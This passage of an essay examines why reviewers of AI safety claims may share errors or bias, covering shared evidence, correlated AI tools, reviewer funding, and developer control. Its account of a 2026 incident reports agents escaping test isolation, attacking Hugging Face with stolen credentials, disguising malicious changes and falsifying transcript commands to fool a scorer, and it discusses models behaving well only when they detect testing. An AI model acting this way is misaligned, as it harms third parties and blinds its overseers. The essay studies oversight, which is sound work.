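### Why AI reviewers may make the same mistakes

In AI reviews, the most direct source of shared error is evidence the developer has chosen. If the developer leaves out one important test result, every reviewer is affected. Presenting the same evidence in several forms doesn't help. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment whose programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, all written by one person, and call this independence "syntactic only". Likewise, a developer that gives reviewers a written report, charts and an interview with the people who wrote the report may have given them the same evidence three times.

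Reviewers can also influence each other directly, as when METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review in 2025. Suppose two reviewers would each pass 40% of unsafe systems if they worked independently, but the second adopts the first one's verdict half the time. After two approvals, the probability that the system is unsafe is 3.0%, compared with 1.7% if the second reviewer had ignored the first. A reviewer who starts from someone else's list of problems may also spend her time checking that list and never think of a problem it omits. But an earlier review can save time and show where to investigate, so she may do better to read it late in her own work than not at all.

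A third possibility is that the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. If it does so whenever a task looks artificial, ten teams that set it artificial tasks will all record good behaviour. This is the case of the hidden flaw, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal it. More tests would help if the model recognised each one only by chance, because it would eventually miss one. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagreed over this possibility in October 2026. A spotless record may even be a warning sign if an ordinary model would have slipped up occasionally.

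The people who do this work also form a small community, and the same people and methods recur. Robin Bloomfield, for example, helped to review Google DeepMind's safety case with a method he had co-developed. When METR investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026, one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research. This overlap isn't improper, since few people have the necessary skills. But colleagues who read the same papers and discuss the same threats are likely to share assumptions, and they may all fail to notice if one is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is among AI reviewers. Knight and Leveson's experiment with students suggests that using reviewers from different institutions would not be enough to remove it.

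### Do AI tools make the same mistakes?

Reviewers increasingly use language models to read documents and grade test results, and these models share blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Counting only joint errors keeps two accurate models from seeming alike just because both are usually right. Models chose the same wrong answer substantially more often when both were individually accurate, and when they had the same developer or underlying architecture.

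The link with accuracy is a problem for reviewers because upgrading to better models may make the models' remaining mistakes more alike. But the paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may have good reason to favour them, which could explain part of the overlap. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from judging a safety case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) treats this kind of similarity as a problem for using AI to supervise AI. Its measure of similarity also counts agreement on correct answers and accounts for the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

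The practical danger in a safety review is that the developer and an outside reviewer use the same model, or closely related ones, to analyse the same evidence. Their agreement would then partly reflect the similarity of their tools rather than independent judgement.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident that METR investigated in 2026 shows how hard it can be for reviewers to avoid sharing the same evidence and blind spots. In July, OpenAI was running many AI agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes both the incident and the inquiry's weaknesses in unusual detail.

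Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had agreed on seven questions with the company, about matters such as what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used data that OpenAI supplied, but they could not search its systems or run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

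At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Any number of analysts reading those transcripts would have had the same gaps in their evidence. METR pointed out the limitation, and OpenAI provided a much broader set on a later visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

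The agents had also interfered with the evidence. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make cheating resemble a legitimate solution. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that an agent had altered a log without being detected, which would have misled both METR and OpenAI.

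Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), far too much for three people to read in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR often had to rely on conclusions it could not properly check.

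METR reported three weaknesses in this approach. The investigators may have missed some of the assistants' errors. At first they did not notice that one assistant had overlooked a large amount of data and that another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants' biases may also have influenced the investigators' impressions, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Finally, METR could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled it, though it saw no specific sign of this.

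In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The assistant that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another assistant to check the summary, it said the first assistant might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates why a second opinion from the same model deserves little extra weight.

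METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI assistants' mistakes, but it also says nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. The realistic alternative was probably a much narrower inquiry, so using the assistants seems reasonable. METR finished its report without seeing OpenAI's account of the incident, but OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for that account, so a reader should not count the two reports as separate confirmations where they agree.

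### How to make reviewers' errors less alike

New evidence usually helps more than another reader of the old evidence. In the example with hidden flaws, approval by two reviewers leaves a 2.7% probability that the system is unsafe. Approval by a third reviewer who reads the same documents lowers this only to 2.3%. If the third reviewer gathers her own evidence and passes 40% of unsafe systems, regardless of what the others missed, her approval lowers it to 1.1%. Even if she is a poor reviewer who passes 70% of unsafe systems, it falls to 1.9%. Her evidence may well be worse than the developer's, but that matters less than whether it could reveal a flaw that the developer's cannot.

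Different methods can help for the same reason, provided that they do not all depend on one assumption. A behavioural test and an examination of a model's internal workings could fail in unrelated ways. But if the developer's description of how people will use the model is wrong, reviewers could get reassuring results from both about the wrong situation. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove those causes, rather than trusting chance to make backup systems fail separately. Knight and Leveson also describe a project in which people prepared two specifications independently and compared them before anyone wrote a program. Safety reviewers could similarly list, separately, how a system might cause harm and reconcile their lists before looking at the developer's.

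It also helps if some reviewers have a different aim. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers appoint challengers, both inside and outside the company, whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case. This could counter a bias that the developer's staff and a sympathetic outsider might share. Reviewers from other professions should also help, because they know different examples of how things go wrong. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, for instance, found some of their best objections in ordinary software accidents that had nothing to do with AI. But their background helps only if they use it, and a specialist who relies on AI researchers for every technical judgement will repeat the researchers' mistakes.

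The easiest step is for reviewers to write down their judgements and reasons before they talk to each other or read anyone else's review, which a capture-recapture estimate also requires. This doesn't help them find a flaw that is hidden in the evidence they share, so reviewers should also state which evidence they gathered themselves and which they took from the developer.

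## How much do money and loyalty bend a reviewer's judgement?

Reviewers who use separate evidence and different methods may still all have a reason to approve, such as a salary, shares or the hope of more work. Suppose that in the running example there is a 30% chance that such an incentive makes the reviewer approve regardless of what she finds. Otherwise she judges as before and passes 40% of unsafe systems. Her false-pass rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, and the probability that a system she approves is unsafe rises from 4.3% to 6.1%.

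A panel reduces the damage much more when the pressure acts on each member separately than when it acts on all of them at once, for example because the same company pays them all. The table gives the probability that the system is unsafe given that every reviewer has approved it.

| Chance that pressure decides the verdict | One reviewer | Three reviewers, separate pressures | Three reviewers, one shared pressure |
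|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

Pressure that all reviewers share works like a flaw that none of them can see. If it decides the verdict 30% of the time, adding reviewers can't bring the probability that the system is unsafe below 3.2%.

Pressure changes a review only when the reviewer would otherwise have objected, so it does the most damage to the reviews of skilled reviewers. If a reviewer misses only 5% of unsafe systems, a 30% chance of decisive pressure raises the probability that an approved system is unsafe from 0.6% to 3.6%. If the reviewer misses 80%, the same pressure raises it from 8.2% to 8.7%. A developer that hires a more skilled reviewer but leaves the pressure in place therefore loses much of the benefit.

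People often give extra weight to criticism from a reviewer who had a reason to stay quiet. This is justified only if pressure mainly suppresses the weaker objections, which seems likely. In the model, however, pressure suppresses correct and mistaken objections in the same proportion. If reviewers also reject 10% of safe systems by mistake, a rejection therefore raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 40%, with or without the pressure.

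Nobody has measured how often pressure determines the outcome of an AI safety review. Researchers have measured similar effects in other fields, and the results range from moderate to very large.

### Experts who know which side hired them

US courts hear from psychologists and psychiatrists about how dangerous an offender is, and usually one side has hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 such experts to score the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The "prosecution" experts gave higher risk scores on average. The gap was as large as about 0.8 standard deviations on a psychopathy checklist that requires much personal judgement, and at most about half that on a more mechanical scale based on facts such as the offender's age and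 past convictions.

All the experts saw the same files, and the researchers assigned each one to a side, so lawyers could not pick sympathetic experts. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of loyalty to a client.

A rough calculation converts the result into a false-pass rate. Suppose reviewers' impressions of an unsafe system follow a bell curve, and the 40% with the most favourable impressions pass it. Suppose loyalty then moves everyone's impression 0.4 standard deviations towards approval, which is half of the largest gap between the two sides. About 56% would now pass the system, and the probability that it is unsafe after an approval would be 5.9%. This is close to the 6.1% from the first calculation, so a 30% chance of decisive pressure is not an extreme assumption. With the smaller gap from the mechanical scale, the probability that an approved system is unsafe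 would be about 5.1%.

A safety review has no opposing side, so someone reviewing an AI system may feel less partisan than an expert witness. But this also means that no rival expert challenges her in front of a judge. Deciding whether a catastrophic risk counts as "low" seems closer to scoring the psychopathy checklist, which takes judgement, than to counting convictions.

### Who pays the auditor

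Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who reported their pollution to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

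Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violating plants, a false-pass rate of 88%. In the running example, approval from such an auditor would lower the probability that the system is unsafe only from 10% to 8.9%.

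The reforms led to an 80% drop in the share of plants that auditors wrongly reported as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less. The 80% covers several pollutants. If it also held for particulates alone, the false-pass rate would fall to about 18%. That would mean pressure had been deciding roughly 85% of the verdicts on offending plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from cutting the financial tie and how much came from the auditors knowing that somebody might check their work. This matters for AI because a central fund could pay the reviewers, but nobody can check their findings by measuring a model's risk directly. The size of the effect may also not carry over, because these auditors did routine work for firms that mainly wanted a certificate, while a research group that reviews AI systems may care a lot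 about being right.

An older change in how credit rating agencies were paid comes closer to isolating the effect of the fee. Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from a generous rating.

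Moody's rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change. But nobody assigned the new fees at random, and Standard & Poor's may have had other reasons to revise its standards. The comparison also doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. Still, the comparison suggests that who pays can affect a professional judgement, even at a firm with a reputation to protect.

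### Industry-sponsored drug studies

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with the studies' own results.

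The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who had received which treatment. A reader who looked only for sloppy work would therefore not have noticed a problem.

These figures reflect much more than biased judgement. Companies may sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to work, compare them with weak alternatives, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how much money sways a person judging fixed evidence. It fits the case of a developer that runs its own tests and writes its own safety report better, because it includes the effects of all the sponsor's choices.

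### Reputation and disclosure

The usual reply to this evidence is that reviewers have to protect their reputations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. An auditor known for passing dangerous systems would be little help to a developer that wanted to reassure the public.

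Reputation keeps a reviewer honest only if mistakes come to light and people trace them to her. Suppose she wrongly passes a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing an obvious disaster. There is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one, leaving her reputation intact. Bond defaults are public and fairly common, yet ratings still changed when the fees did. Reputation should matter more for smaller questions, such as whether a test was done properly, because other researchers can find an error within weeks.

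A reviewer also has a reputation with the public and with the developers who decide whether to invite her back. Being known as strict helps her with the public but may hurt her with developers.

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest. In the experiment most often cited against it, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate how much money was in each of several jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Advisers who had looked more closely suggested amounts. They suggested about $16.50 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if this was not disclosed to the estimators and about $24 if it was.

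Estimators who learned about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they made larger errors than those who knew nothing about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount their advice, and that they may feel freer to do so once they have given fair warning.

Advising people about jars of coins is very different from reviewing safety, and the advisers had no professional standing to lose. But choosing the right discount is also difficult for readers of a safety review. They can learn from a disclosure that the chance of decisive pressure is above zero, but not whether it is 3% or 60%, and the first table shows how much that difference matters. Disclosure is still useful, because without it readers can't adjust at all.

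### METR's money, access and friends

Much of the argument about outside reviewers of AI concerns METR, which has reviewed more AI safety claims than most. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), it also refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees, and it raised $71 million in six months, mainly from donations. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

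Refusing fees removes the mechanism that seems to have operated in Gujarat and on Wall Street. Critics argue that other ties remain.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR accepts free tokens from AI developers. Gyges considers these as good as money because tokens are the developers' main product. Where figures are public, the amounts look small beside METR's budget. The free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than 1% of what METR raised in those six months, so METR could probably have paid for it.

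Only the developer can give reviewers access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, so even a reviewer who refuses every fee may worry about losing it. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they do not "play nice".

The argument about donors relies on less direct connections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have invested in Anthropic. They are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR separated in 2023. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but that its latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He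 suspects that somebody intended the money to reach METR this way, but admits he can't prove it.

The writer Kevin Bass made a similar accusation in a viral post in September 2026 and called for a congressional inquiry. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claims without checking them. Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

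This chain could bias a verdict only if METR's staff expected a harsh review to reduce Anthropic's value and a donor two or three steps away to punish them for it. That seems a much weaker pressure than a fee from the company under review. These donors also give because they worry about catastrophes from AI, so pleasing them might mean exaggerating the danger. A bias in that direction would make a favourable verdict more convincing. Still, if the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total, and a cautious organisation would not want to depend on it.

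The personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR itself discloses, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Several of its staff used to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. The forensic experts shifted their scores for a client they hardly knew, so it would be surprising if strong social ties had no effect on METR's reviews.

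METR's conduct provides some evidence against such bias. On 5 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reviewer that mainly wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish that criticism just before a share sale.

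Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that pressure never decides METR's verdicts and that it does so 30% of the time. If an honest reviewer would certainly have made one such criticism, seeing it raises the probability that pressure never decides the verdicts from 50% to 59%. Three separate criticisms would raise it to about 74%. A few unwelcome findings are therefore good evidence that a reviewer doesn't always give way to pressure, but much weaker evidence that it never does.

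### Proposed rules for outside reviewers

Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for AI auditors, many of them borrowed from finance. Auditors' pay should not depend on the result. Auditing firms should not rely heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but it might have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company under review, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. People who move between developers and auditors should wait out a cooling-off period.

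They make exceptions because few people have the necessary skills and many of those people own shares in AI companies. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Under one such exception, a recent employee of a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. Strict rules can exclude skilled reviewers, and a disinterested reviewer who doesn't understand the system will miss more flaws. In the running example, a reviewer with no conflict who passes 58% of unsafe systems through ignorance is as useful as the skilled one who gives way 30% of the time.

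Brundage and colleagues recognise that a fixed fee is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. They want research into ways of paying auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment supports giving this priority over further disclosure. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they also have an interest in the rules.

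The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks both the group and its standard are inadequate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the movement of staff and money between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of every conflict. He thinks the answer is yes, and to show why, he asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charities had a name like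 "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators had one like "Cleaner Futures".

The checklist in the AEF-1 standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under review or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses someone who left such a job last month or has an offer of one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

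Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are real. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman found this in the disclosures that METR published with the assessment. In the same assessment, METR told the public that Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, which suggests that the job talks did not decide the overall finding, though they could have softened parts of it.

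OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement on that ground alone. A tie to a competitor would normally push a reviewer towards an unfavourable verdict, so it gives less reason to doubt a favourable one. Guidelines for American heart specialists let experts with such ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

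AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts could cover most of these cases if evaluators interpret it broadly, but Bak-Coleman complains that no specific question prompts them to. Adding questions about recent jobs, job offers and family would easily fix that. Fear of losing access is much harder to address on a form, because every evaluator who hopes to get access again would have to declare it.

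### Shares and deadlines inside the company

Internal reviewers depend on the developer for their salaries and careers, and often own its shares. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit teams independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

A disaster could make a company's shares worthless, so an employee with a large holding has a financial reason to stop a very dangerous release. But suppose that objecting would delay a release and cut the value of her shares by 5%. She would then gain financially by objecting only if she thought the release had more than a 5% chance of wiping out the company. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that large would be far too high for the public, but it would not give her a financial reason to object.

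People who want to speak freely about a company may have to give up their shares in it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, an account of departures in 2024, reports that the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

A short deadline can weaken a review as much as money can, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a reviewer with two weeks misses 40% of flaws, and her chance of noticing a flaw is the same in each week. With only one week, she would miss about 63% (the square root of 0.4). After her approval, the probability that the system is unsafe would be 6.6%, slightly higher than if there were a 30% chance that pressure decided her verdict.

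David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His complaint was largely about speed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his essay for *The Atlantic*, in which he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He objected to releasing systems first and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, an approach he said begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

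OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, it had recently cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. An unfavourable internal finding can therefore stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when the problem is obvious.

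Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In a commentary on the essay, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. These criticisms concern pace, expertise and culture, and do not allege that managers told Robinson what his reports should conclude. They still matter to someone reading those reports, because a hurried and optimistic team will overlook more.

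### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. All three had worried that new designs would make AI models' reasoning harder to monitor.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected the researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation. Its security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers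 had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. The company said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for raising concerns about monitoring. The reason Balesni heard was that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

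Wang received a different explanation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes her as saying that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not the problem.

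On 9 October OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. It added that it generally keeps employment matters private. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

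Neither account is enough to establish whether OpenAI retaliated against the researchers. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would have a strong incentive not to admit it, so OpenAI would probably have issued much the same denial either way. The researchers also have reputations to protect, and may sincerely misjudge why they lost their jobs. The three different explanations could mean that one investigation found three offences, or that the company was looking for excuses.

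What the remaining staff believe matters more to anyone relying on OpenAI's reviews than which side of the dispute is right. On 11 September, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. By mid-October, he was reporting that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but such fear is a natural reaction to the dismissals, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

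Fear of this kind can affect both internal and external reviews. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers about the Hugging Face incident. If they had been frightened, they would have told METR less, and METR's refusal of fees would not have prevented that. A reader who assumes that internal and external approvals are subject to separate pressures would then be too optimistic, because frightened employees also withhold information from outside reviewers.

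A review team can also become more lenient when strict reviewers leave, even if those who stay are as strict and honest as before. Suppose a team has four strict reviewers, who each miss 20% of flaws, and four lenient ones, who each miss 60%. The average miss rate is 40%. If two of the strict reviewers leave, it rises to about 47%.

Korbak wants developers to write clear rules on how their staff may deal with auditors, which would at least let cautious employees know what they can safely say. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for employees who reveal that a company has withheld or manipulated information. Rewards would give employees a financial reason to speak up, but might also lead some to report problems that don't exist.

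## What if the developer chooses the reviewer, the evidence and what is published?

Approval from a skilled, honest reviewer with no ties to the developer can still mislead readers if the developer decides which verdicts they see. Suppose that in the running example the developer approaches up to three reviewers, one after another, and publishes only the first favourable report. Safe systems pass the first review, while unsafe ones get up to three chances to pass. If the reviewers' errors are independent, all three object to an unsafe system with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so the developer gets an approval to publish for the other 78.4% of unsafe systems. Out of 1,000 systems, all 900 safe ones and about 78 of the 100 unsafe ones receive a published approval. That approval therefore lowers the probability that a system is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.0%. A reader who assumes the developer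 approached just one reviewer will wrongly put it at 4.3%.

| Reviewers the developer can try | Probability unsafe if it publishes one approval and hides any objections | Probability unsafe if all of them approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.001% |

Extra reviewers make a unanimous approval more convincing, but they make an approval that the developer has picked out of several less convincing.

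Hiding objections does not weaken a published approval if the developer has only one attempt. An unsafe system still passes 40% of the time, so a reader who sees the approval should still put the chance that the system is unsafe at 4.3%. Hiding objections harms readers in the other 60% of unsafe cases, because they never get the warning. The approval is weaker evidence when the developer can try again with another reviewer or more flattering evidence. Trying again is reasonable if the developer has fixed the problem first, but readers need to know what changed.

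A developer that knows the reviewers can get a similar result without hiding anything, by choosing a lenient one. Suppose half of the available reviewers are strict and miss 20% of unsafe systems, while half are lenient and miss 60%. Approval from a reviewer picked at random leaves a 4.3% probability that the system is unsafe, compared with 6.3% for approval from a lenient reviewer. The developer may favour lenient reviewers unintentionally, by inviting back the people it found easy to work with.

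### The prosecutor's investigation

A developer can influence a review's conclusion just as much by controlling the evidence, even when nobody hides a result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially sees a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must tell the judge exactly how the investigation works and report the result truthfully.

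Without an investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a vaguer investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so to her an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. The conviction rate is now 60%, double the rate with a perfect investigation.

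The judge reasons correctly throughout, but the investigation does not reduce the number of mistakes she makes. She convicts 30 innocent people, whereas she would have acquitted 30 guilty people without the investigation.

A developer could do the same to a board that will release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe is no more than 5%. If that probability is 10% before testing, the developer's ideal test would clear every safe model and about 47% of unsafe ones, so a model that passes would have exactly a 5% probability of being unsafe. The board would then release about 95% of models, compared with 90% if the test were perfect, and all the additional models would be unsafe.

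The board could protect itself by committing to a stricter standard. If it insisted on 1%, the developer would have to choose a test that missed at most one unsafe model in eleven. But this works only if the board knows how often the test misses an unsafe model, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge does. Readers of AI safety reviews usually don't know this, so they are in a worse position than the judge. Developers don't know it either, so they can't tune a test as precisely as the prosecutor does.

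Developers can choose which version of a model outsiders test, when, and in what setting. The setting matters because it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific conditions of the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That is sensible advice for a developer that wants to learn about its model, but it leaves the choice of time and depth with the developer.

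OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious method of bypassing them for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. The cause may just have been a tight schedule, but the institute's earlier work could not confirm that the fix had worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it had chosen.

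### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued in 1981 that selective publication should fail to hide bad results. Suppose each developer holds a review that grades its system from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. It can publish the review or keep it private, but it can't alter it. If nobody published, readers would assume an average grade of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume that silent developers had a 2 on average, so those with a 3 would publish, and after that those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and readers would be able to infer their grade.

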